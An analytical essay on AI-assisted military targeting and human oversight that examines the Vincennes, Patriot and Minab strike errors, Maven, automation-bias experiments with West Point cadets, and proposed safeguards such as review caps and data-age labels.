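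AGAMOTTO worked better at the simpler task of replaying a leader's own plan. It could move the simulated squad along a chosen route to estimate how long the route would take and at what range fighting would begin. These simulations still leave out much of what a real squad would do, because the soldiers cannot enter or take cover in buildings, send scouts ahead or call for artillery. Corbett also did not use the simulator's weather. He proposes starting the learning from the leader's plan instead of from random movements, which might save time but is untested.

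### Why planning is the easier test

AGAMOTTO receives the enemy's expected position as an input. A real squad leader may have only a report that somebody saw armed men near the village two hours ago. Schubert and colleagues took the same shortcut in their planning program for mechanised platoons. Its enemy movements come from a 2003 demonstration in which other software combined reports from scattered sensors into a picture of an advancing battalion. They gave their planner the recorded true positions rather than that picture, which had gaps and errors.

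The DASH experiments also provided most of the information about the situation in advance. In DASH-2, the targets were already identified. In DASH-3, the 20 pages of briefing were in effect a finished situational assessment, written by the people who had invented the scenario.

Given such a briefing, a computer can check most of a plan by calculating whether the aircraft has enough fuel, the missile has enough range and the tanker arrives on time. Checking an assessment is harder because the answer may not be in the data, as when a decoy copies a radar's signal perfectly. The opponent also has a reason to make the assessment wrong.

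A system can score highly on planning and still fail often if it misidentifies targets. Suppose that a plan works only if it is viable and the software has identified the target correctly. If 60 percent of identifications are correct and 97 percent of plans are viable, about 58 percent of plans will work. Making every plan viable would raise this to only 60 percent, while raising identification accuracy to the analysts' 84 percent would raise it to 81 percent. These figures come from different tests, so this rough calculation is not an estimate for any real system.

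MASH may have included some assessment. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the tools identified and categorised "potential entities", but Henley describes the same function as recommending what actions a force can take against a target. Ohlund wants future experiments to use ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but judges would find it harder to agree on which plans were viable.

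A proper test of assessment would give people and software the same incomplete and contradictory reports, some of them outdated or caused by decoys. The organisers would know the truth and could count how often each side correctly identified the objects, their relations and the enemy's intentions. They could also measure how well each side's confidence matched its accuracy. None of the published DASH results includes such a measure. The judges in Las Vegas would have had no reason to mark down a plan to attack a building that a database wrongly listed as a barracks, provided the plan had the right weapon, enough fuel and a safe route.

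## What happened when fast assessments were acted on in war?

On February 28, 2026, cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, that a US military database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The strike is the most recent of three well-documented cases in which armed forces acted on a wrong assessment. In all three, correct information existed but did not reach the person who made the decision. The error entered at a different point each time, so a remedy for one case might not have helped in another.

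| Case | Where the error entered | Time available | Information that could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | The crew's reading of the radar data | Minutes | The ship's own altitude data |
| Patriot batteries, 2003 | The software's classification of aircraft | Seconds | Tracks from other sensors |
| Minab school, 2026 | A database entry that was years out of date | Days, for a fixed building | An analyst's note, satellite images, the school's website |

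### USS Vincennes: correct data, wrong reading

On July 3, 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an attacking F-14 and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a network of radars and computers that tracked aircraft automatically.

The Vincennes had opened fire on Iranian gunboats whose crews had turned their guns on its helicopter, minutes before the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas. For the next 3 minutes and 45 seconds, one team in the ship's command centre was busy trying to sink the boats, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

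The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports the official inquiry led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's recordings showed the airliner climbing steadily, but crew members reported that it was descending. They also linked it to a military identification signal that probably came from another aircraft, still on the ground at Bandar Abbas. That mistaken link was a human error in data association, made because an operator had left the equipment pointing at the airport after the airliner had moved on.

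Errors about the airliner persisted after the battle, in the first public account of it. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account, given by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, with Fogarty's findings. Crowe said the airliner was flying at more than 500 mph and at 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving, and outside the normal air corridor. Fogarty found that it was flying at 400 to 475 mph and at 10,000 feet, climbing, and inside the corridor.

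All these errors made the airliner look more like an attacker, so they were probably not independent. A crew that expects an attack may read each doubtful figure as a sign of one. The investigators thought that stress and unconscious distortion of the data could have played a major role. If the crew's expectation produced all three mistaken signs, they added no evidence of an attack.

Whether the airliner was descending mattered a great deal. In the earlier example of a ship on the open sea, with a base rate of 1 in 10, an aircraft flying towards the ship was 85 percent likely to be hostile if it was descending, but only about 5 percent likely if it was not. Misreading one correct measurement could therefore lead a crew to conclude that an aircraft was probably hostile when it was probably an airliner.

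The crew had time to check whether the airliner was climbing. An airliner that climbs 2,000 feet a minute gains more than 300 feet in ten seconds, so two altitude readings ten seconds apart would have been enough. But the people who could have compared the readings lacked the attention to do so because they were also dealing with a surface battle. Time reported that Captain Will Rogers received the faulty information and ordered the launch of two missiles. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* quotes Crowe as saying that Rogers "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" that the aircraft was not joining the fight.

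The computer's information was already correct, so a faster computer would not have helped. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci announced changes to the devices that display critical information on approaching targets, and psychological testing for Aegis operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. If a display computes whether an aircraft is climbing or descending, the operator doesn't have to remember its previous altitude. The Navy disciplined nobody. Carlucci and Crowe held that the mistakes did not come from negligence and that Iran bore heavy responsibility for the deaths.

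### Patriot: a missile that was an aircraft

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The software had misclassified both aircraft, showing the Tornado on screen as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

These labels also made the crews believe they had only seconds to respond, as they would if a missile were diving at their radar. A crew that knows the object is an aircraft can usually call other units to ask whose it is. The software's misclassification left no time for that check, which might have revealed the mistake.

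Two official bodies explained the Tornado's loss differently. US Central Command's investigation board blamed a faulty transponder, the device that transmits an aircraft's identity in response to a radar signal. According to the command's statement in Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, the crew that shot down the aircraft followed its procedures and fired in "perceived self-defense". A silent transponder explains why the Tornado did not identify itself as friendly, but not why software classified it as a missile.

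The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot system as a whole. Its published summary compares nine Iraqi ballistic missiles with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft. The Army had trained Patriot crews to trust the software, which suits a war with heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq almost everything in the sky was friendly.

Friendly flights so outnumbered missiles that a system with few errors could still be dangerous. The batteries wrongly engaged two of 41,000 flights, or one in 20,500. But they engaged only 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, so 18 percent of their engagements were mistakes. The lack of a transponder signal was also weak evidence that an object was a missile. If one friendly transponder in 100 failed, 410 flights would be silent, compared with nine missiles, so a silent object would have only about a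 2 percent chance of being a missile. Nearly all the remaining evidence would have to come from its flight path.

The board concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that troops should have had a greater role in choosing targets, SpaceNews reported. It also found that the identification systems performed poorly and that the military could not combine Patriot's radar data with information from other sensors. These findings are connected, because a crew with more authority but no information beyond the software's label would have had little reason to overrule it. A track from another radar that had followed the Tornado on its way home would have given the crew grounds to do so.

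The Patriot's errors also affected pilots' assessments. In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which bombed a radar in response, according to Fox News. The board still called the system a "substantial success" against missiles. It said the identification problem was "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had managed a robust fix, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

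### Minab: an old label and a fast list

At Minab, the deadline came from the attacker's own plan, and the error was years old. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school had once been part of a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, but anyone could have checked online that it was now a separate school. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound. By 2016, a fence divided the school from the base and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). A Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found an outdoor play area on Google Earth from as early as 2017. Air Force Times notes that the school also had a website and was active on social media.

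The US military's target database did not include these changes. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that an analyst noticed them in 2019 and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody updated its entry. An unnamed US official gave AP a similar account and said the people who developed the target did not know it was a school.

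The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which maintains the database, had also not made Iran's navy a top priority, concentrating instead on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea, according to The New York Times (2026).

In data fusion terms, the military had two records of one building and never associated them. The commander could not use the correct record because the software could not retrieve it.

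Independently of the 2019 note, the Pentagon's software for developing targets contained alerts that intelligence was out of date and needed new verification. According to The New Arab, three unnamed sources told CNN that officials bypassed repeated warnings of this kind for "expediency", and that doing so directly contributed to the strike. Central Command did not respond to The New Arab's request for comment.

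Maven, the targeting software, then passed on the old label. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg that Maven included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day of the war. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on lists of proposed targets took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), which summarises Bloomberg's findings. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

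One group whose job was to catch such errors, the civilian-harm specialists, did not assess the site. Bloomberg linked their absence to staff cuts and to decisions about their role. Allam (2026) reports in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* that the Pentagon started a programme in 2022 that called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, and ended it in 2025. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief at the office that Congress had created for this work, told AP that the cuts stopped the office from updating no-strike lists, which name protected sites such as schools and hospitals. He said people at the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date.

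On February 28, a school day, teachers telephoned parents to collect their children after news came that bombs were falling on Tehran. Many children were still waiting when the missiles hit. A UN fact-finding mission reported that a US airstrike hit the school with two cruise missiles and killed 157 people, 123 of them children. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Airwars, a London group that records civilian casualties, identified 157 of the dead by name and puts the total between 157 and 168. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults were killed.

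### What the military has acknowledged

The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, 2026, nearly nine months after the strike, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Outsiders can check the satellite images, the website and the identities of the dead. The accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed alerts, Maven's recommendation and the staff's confidence in it rest on unnamed sources, some of whom may want to shift blame to another office. The outdated label is the best supported of the internal failures because reports from different news organisations agree on it. There is less evidence for the claim that staff were overconfident.

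The first findings leaked within two weeks. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes a New York Times report that officers at Central Command had created the strike's coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data. But months later President Trump said, "I don't think it was us." Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, came closer to an admission when he testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

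Investigators submitted their findings on the Iran school strike to Central Command in April. In July, members of Congress demanded their release (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, senior officials planned to withhold them until after the November 3 midterm elections, according to Bloomberg's sources, as cited in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021.

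The delay affects safety as well as accountability. The military normally assesses strike damage in three stages. In the third, analysts review all the relevant images and intelligence. According to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), three unnamed sources said that nobody had ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and that Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews. A US official replied that the separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage because the case needed a body independent of the agencies involved. The official also said that the failures went back years.

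Even if the official is right about the procedure, officers elsewhere were still choosing targets from the same database. The faster side in the OODA loop is supposed to benefit from seeing the results of its actions sooner. At Minab, US forces acted within a day of starting the war, but four months later they had not shared the lessons of the mistake.

### People or software?

In March, *Semafor* published *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), which relied on former officials and people familiar with the campaign. In their account, the compound was a "deliberate target", meaning one that staff select in advance, and it probably came from a list the US had built up over decades. Military AI was mostly for finding unknown or moving targets. Analysts had missed a wall and an entrance in satellite photos. Software that compared images, or a simple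 internet search, might have found the school.

Some of this has held up. The wrong label predated Maven's role in the war, and the military had similar problems before it used AI on this scale. In Syria in the mid-2010s, target data were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Retired general David Petraeus also believes that a person made the final decision at Minab. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

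Bloomberg's later report weakens the claim that AI played little part. If Maven recommended the school, the software contributed, although it was repeating a human error. The recommendation may also have made the database's label look better supported than it was. A recommendation computed from that label contains no new evidence about the building, so an officer who treats the two as independent sources counts the label twice.

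The argument that speed removed the checks starts from the number of targets. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review a target, and that "mistakes will be made". A process too slow to strike 1,000 targets in a day would probably have produced a shorter list. The school might not have been on that list, and the same reviewers could have examined it more carefully.

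But the check that would have saved the school was quick. If it takes ten minutes to compare an old satellite image of a building with a recent one and search for its name online, checking 1,000 targets takes 167 hours of work, or about 17 hours for a team of ten. Albergotti's sources describe a human review in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, which is long enough. The building had also been on the list for years. Commanders could have used the hours that Maven saved to verify targets instead of adding more.

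It is still unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check of whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

The two explanations are compatible. People let the label go out of date and reportedly bypassed the alerts. The software let forces act on far more such labels in a day, and apparently gave some officers a reason to feel safe doing so. Speed matters most when errors in the data are rare but serious. If one entry in 1,000 misses a change like the one at Minab, a force that strikes 100 targets will probably avoid all such errors, while one that strikes 13,000, roughly the US total in the first weeks of the war, can expect to hit 13 wrongly labeled targets.

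Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks a decision afterwards, whether a person or a machine made it. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing military tasks can speed up this type of error.

### Changes since Minab

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to the software since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more publicly available information, which in Minab's case would have included the school's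 website, and strengthened the procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes. Maven also cannot correct the official databases, so an anomaly it detects stays in the original record until a person changes it, and another program that reads that record may repeat the error. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that outdated intelligence could cause deadly mistakes.

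The flags' usefulness will depend on how people respond to them. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 sites on a target list have become civilian, and that Maven flags 90 percent of these and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. It would produce about 104 flags, of which only four or five would be correct. An analyst who has cleared 20 false flags in a row may be inclined to clear the next one quickly. Yet a 4 percent chance that a building is a school is enough to justify delaying a strike on it. Examining all the flags, at half an hour each, would take 52 hours of work.

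The old system also issued warnings, and if CNN's sources are right, officials bypassed them. A stronger safeguard would block a target from moving forward until someone had recorded a new review of it. The changes that The Yeshiva World lists concern software and procedures, not the number of specialists who assess civilian harm. Lewis said that militaries don't get features to prevent civilian harm in AI tools because they rarely ask for them.

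### Has AI targeting reduced civilian harm?

One strike cannot show whether targeting software makes civilian deaths more or less common overall, because the software might prevent other errors that never become news. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, November 2026) presents an analysis in which The Intercept and Airwars looked for an overall effect in an earlier war.

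During the 2019 US raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two people and cost their friend Barakat an arm. Barakat said the three were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

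Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but that did not establish whether its occupants threatened the raid, which depended on their relation to the fighting and their intentions. Better detection can therefore expose more civilians to attack if the assessment that follows does not also improve.

The main analysis covers Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's image recognition in December 2017, and compares the two years before with the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), except for the deaths per strike, which are calculated from them.

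| Alleged US strikes in Somalia | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths roughly tripled, mainly because the number of strikes more than doubled. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, chance alone would produce a difference of this size about a quarter of the time.

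Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. This is a fair reading of the figures, but they do not show that Maven increased harm either. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which removed a requirement of near certainty before a strike. Officers lower in the chain of command could also approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more.

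These changes could hide an effect of the software. In a hypothetical case where looser rules doubled the number of deaths per strike and Maven cut it by a third, deaths per strike would still rise by a third, which is close to what the table shows. Looser rules alone could also produce that increase, as could Maven making targeting worse. The rules also changed about nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period mixes strikes under the old and new rules.

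The counts are uncertain too. Airwars relies on reports of civilian deaths and on attributing strikes to US forces. The military's own figures have been much lower. In April 2018, US Africa Command announced that a strike near El Buur had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that the dead included a woman and a child, its first confirmed civilian casualties in Somalia, according to The Intercept (2019). The command has said it assesses the allegations it receives from Airwars.

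Asked about the analysis, Palantir called its technology "critical" to deterring wars and protecting civilians in them, but it gave no figures that would test this claim. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon. A useful test would compare strikes made with and without Maven under the same rules and in the same period. The Pentagon could make that comparison, but it rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

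## Can a person check the assessment in the time that is left?

Pentagon officials stress that commanders, not Maven, decide on strikes. A commander therefore has the authority to stop a mistaken attack, but needs time and information to judge whether to stop it. The safety driver in Tempe had the authority to brake at any time, but was looking at a phone. An attentive officer with a minute to spare is not much better able to catch a mistake if the screen shows only a target's label and an approve button.

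A person can check an assessment only in the time left after the software finishes it. If a ship must fire within 60 seconds and its software takes 45 seconds to produce a recommendation, an officer has 15 seconds to read it, compare it with other evidence and act. Faster software leaves more time to check each recommendation, unless the commander uses the speed to generate more of them.

### Taking back the wheel

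Researchers have measured this problem most thoroughly in driving. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant does something else. The car then sounds an alarm, perhaps because a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, and the researchers time how long the participant takes to intervene. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*, combined 129 such studies and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road, and less time if the situation was urgent or they had already practised a takeover.

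Suppose the car approaching the cones at 25 metres per second alerts its driver when the first cone is 100 metres away. The car travels 68 metres before an average driver acts. It needs another 45 metres to stop when braking at 7 m/s², so it reaches the first cone at about 48 kilometres an hour. If the alert comes at 200 metres instead, the same driver can stop with gentle braking. Many drivers take longer than average to act, and Zhang and colleagues found that response times also vary more in conditions where the average is longer.

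A driver who has taken the wheel may still not understand the scene. In *"Take Over!"* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues found that drivers with five seconds' warning of an obstacle reacted sooner than drivers with seven, but generally made worse decisions. In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Lu, Coster and de Winter showed 34 people animated traffic scenes lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. The participants then placed the other cars on a plan of the road from memory and estimated their relative speeds. Their placement of the cars stopped improving somewhere between 7 and 12 seconds, but their speed estimates were still improving at 20.

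A driver who takes the wheel after 2.7 seconds may therefore know that a truck is in the next lane but not how fast it is approaching, which determines whether changing lanes is safe. In Endsley's terms, the driver has perceived the truck but cannot yet project where it will be. Five seconds, the minimum that ARI proposes for a human decision to use lethal force, would be too short for a driver even to take in the full layout of the road.

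*From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026), a study of ambulance crews, cites research showing that people who monitor an automated system detect its failures more slowly than people doing the task themselves. An officer who can veto an automatic launch may have the same difficulty, because the job consists mostly of watching the system make correct decisions.

### Cadets and aircraft

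A person checking a machine's recommendation may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it, or algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is reliable. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tried to measure both tendencies in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they classified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and part of the picture obscured. In most rounds they then received advice that was randomly right or wrong, and they could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested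 or still in testing.

Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022. The results for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

| Result | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
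| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the AI's advice when it was wrong (estimate adjusted for age, skill and other differences) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow wrong advice. The third row shows the risk better than the second, which also includes rounds in which the advice was right. The adjusted estimates are uncertain, but their 95 percent ranges do not overlap: 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public.

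The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to believe. The cadets had AI advice in 516 of the easier rounds, and it should have been correct in about half, or 258. Kahn and colleagues count 229 rejections, which would mean that the cadets turned down nearly nine out of ten correct recommendations. Since the cadets were good at the task, they must often have agreed with the advice already and had no reason to switch. The count apparently includes these cases. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the machine from the cadets' confidence in their first answers, so the experiment is much better evidence about automation bias than about aversion.

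The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but the description made almost no difference to the public. The cadets' response is encouraging if a military tells its officers honestly how well it has tested its software. Neither group responded very differently to an AI than to a human analyst.

Training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the comparison cannot show that it does. The cadets volunteered for a small amount of course credit, answered three years after the public, and had chosen a military career. They were also much better at recognising the aircraft. The public scored 52 percent in practice, hardly better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The estimated gap is still large after adjusting for practice scores, so skill is unlikely to be the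 whole explanation.

The test was also easier than checking a real target. Participants formed their own opinion before receiving the advice, while an analyst using Maven may start from its recommendation. The screen showed everything participants needed to correct the machine. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The advice was wrong about half the time, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found more automation bias when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row may therefore follow the next wrong one more readily than the cadets did.

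A careful officer also cannot correct a policy set higher up. Early reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search for suspected combatants, said operators had only seconds to approve a strike. Kahn and colleagues think this account is probably wrong and attribute the results to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If a commander accepts targets that are 80 percent likely to be correct, a reviewer who applies that standard can expect to approve some wrong ones.

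### What hurry does to judgement

Time pressure can make people trust a machine too much or too little. In research summarised by Hou and colleagues, people who had little time to look at a case before receiving an AI's suggestion relied on it more. People who had enough time after receiving it evaluated it better and were less likely to follow it blindly. An officer with 30 seconds may therefore do better to spend some of them looking at the radar picture before seeing the computer's label.

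Stress can also lead people to reject correct solutions. Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes as an example of a crew overruling a correct machine, though the ship's computer was right about the airliner's altitude, not its identity. In a simulated heart emergency described by Hou and colleagues, paramedics under high stress still carried out the well-practised steps on their checklist but communicated less well and remembered less of the case. A targeting team under similar stress might complete every step of an approval procedure without noticing that the evidence did not fit together. Emergency medicine is only a rough guide to combat, but in both, people must act on incomplete information with lives at stake.

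Even an unhurried check may not make decisions more accurate overall. Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, report that people with AI assistance usually do better than people alone, but rarely better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose software identifies 1,000 targets, 900 of them correctly, and a reviewer rejects half of the wrong ones but also a tenth of the right ones. The review prevents 50 mistaken strikes and loses 90 valid targets, so the share of correct decisions falls from 90 to 86 percent. The review is still worthwhile if a mistaken strike is more than 1.8 times as bad as a missed target, as it usually will be when the target may be a school.

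Gerras and Hill (2025), two professors at the US Army War College, object to the assumption that human judgement must be better than a machine's. They cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's conditions for trusting an expert's intuition: a predictable environment, repeated practice, and quick, clear feedback. War seldom provides these, so Gerras and Hill would treat the advantage of human intuition as a theory to test and develop AI that can make lethal decisions itself. This is a good argument against relying on an officer's gut feeling. But rare events and poor feedback also make it hard to train and test the machine. And a useful check often depends less on intuition than on an ordinary fact from another source, such as a flight schedule.

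### Six thousand plans

Each tool in the DASH experiments could produce more than 6,000 plans in an hour. At one minute per plan, an officer would need more than 100 hours to read them all, so a headquarters would need more than 100 officers to keep up with one tool.

Reading only 60 plans may be acceptable, because a commander needs only one good plan for each problem. Reading only 60 entries from a list of 6,000 targets is different, because each entry may become a strike. In both cases, someone has to choose which 60 to read.

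A random sample gives a good estimate of how often common errors occur. If 30 percent of the plans are invalid, a sample of 60 will contain about 18 invalid ones, and the estimate will usually be within 12 percentage points of the truth. Rare errors are much harder to find. If six of the 6,000 plans would hit a protected building, the sample has only about a 6 percent chance of including any of them. To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one, the officer would have to read about 2,360 plans, which would take 39 hours. Even if 300 of the 6,000 plans were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors about 5 percent of the time, so finding none is weak reassurance.

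The officer could instead let the software rank the plans and read the best three for each of the 20 problems. This is a sensible way to choose among sound plans, but the ranking ignores anything the score doesn't measure. If the database wrongly lists a school as a barracks, all 300 plans for attacking it contain the same mistake, and the top three may be the most efficient ways to destroy a school. The officer could also read the plans the software rates as least certain first, but would then see mistakes in plans it rates as certain last.

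Neither method reveals what the software left out. A reviewer who sees only recommended targets cannot notice a launcher that the detector missed or a clinic that is absent from the map. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Stop Saying "AI"*, that the way a decision support system frames the options can undermine a person's careful consideration of them. For example, an officer given three ways to attack a building may never ask whether to attack it at all.

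Officers may therefore do better to check the facts that the plans share. If the 6,000 plans concern 20 targets, and confirming what each target is takes 15 minutes, five officers can check all 20 in an hour. Correcting one wrong label then removes 300 bad plans. The officers would still need to check the 20 chosen plans, rather than all 6,000, for errors specific to each plan, such as a weapon that does not work through cloud.

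### Remedies

A machine can warn a person before it has settled on an answer. Uber's software in Tempe kept changing its label for the pedestrian, and those changes could have triggered a warning several seconds before the alert the operator received. The cadets' response to the adviser's testing record suggests that trained people use information about reliability. But early warnings are often false, and a driver who gets 19 false alarms for each real one will probably learn to ignore them. A car can partly avoid this problem by slowing slightly while its assessment is uncertain, which gains time whether or not the driver responds.

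The warning must also be simple. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A warning such as "Unidentified object, may enter lane" is probably more useful than a page of probabilities.

A label such as "barracks, last confirmed 11 years ago from one satellite image" shows the age and source of the data, which gives an officer something to check that "barracks, 97 percent" does not. According to Kahn and colleagues, the designs that work best against automation bias encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. A date and a source make this possible but do not ensure it. At Minab, officials reportedly bypassed repeated warnings that the intelligence was out of date.

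People evaluate advice better when they have time after receiving it, which supports a compulsory delay for fixed targets, where the decision can wait. But the delay only helps if there are enough reviewers. Ten reviewers who work eight hours a day and spend ten minutes on each target can check 480 a day. If the software proposes 1,000 a day, a backlog of 2,600 builds up in five days. For the unchecked targets, a 24-hour delay would make the information a day older and might make it worse.

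A second check can catch more errors if it uses a different source from the original assessment. Suppose that 100 targets on a list are wrong, 60 because of an outdated database record and 40 because somebody misread an image. A reviewer who looks at the images again but trusts the database finds 80 percent of the image errors, or 32. Another reviewer with the same materials finds 80 percent of the remaining eight, which leaves about 62 wrong targets on the list. A single reviewer who uses a different source and finds 80 percent of all the errors leaves only 20.

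Reviewers can also lose their independence if they see the machine's answer first. Recording their own judgement beforehand, as the cadets did, guards against this and adds little work when there are 20 targets to check, but it is impractical for thousands of targets or for a missile that arrives in 27 seconds.

A commander could cap the number of targets at what the reviewers can properly check, which is 480 a day for the ten reviewers above. None of the experiments described here tested such a cap, so the case for it rests on arithmetic. A cap would delay strikes on some valid targets, and an enemy could use the time to move. This delay matters little for buildings but a lot for mobile launchers, so a cap should distinguish between them. It should also set a minimum time for each check, because a commander could otherwise meet a higher quota by cutting each check from ten minutes to one.

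### The rules in force

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, and the latest update listed by the Congressional Research Service (2026) is from January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Garamone's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), people who authorise or operate the weapons must also use appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

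The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some supervised defences against time-critical attacks, such as a gun that protects a crewed ship. ARI's proposed five-second rule has a similar exemption.

The directive applies less clearly to targeting software. Maven recommends targets and a person approves them, so Maven is not an autonomous weapon under the directive's definition. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the directive lacks specific testing protocols for AI. Critics at ARI (2026) add that the directive does not define "human judgment" and that the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without Congress.

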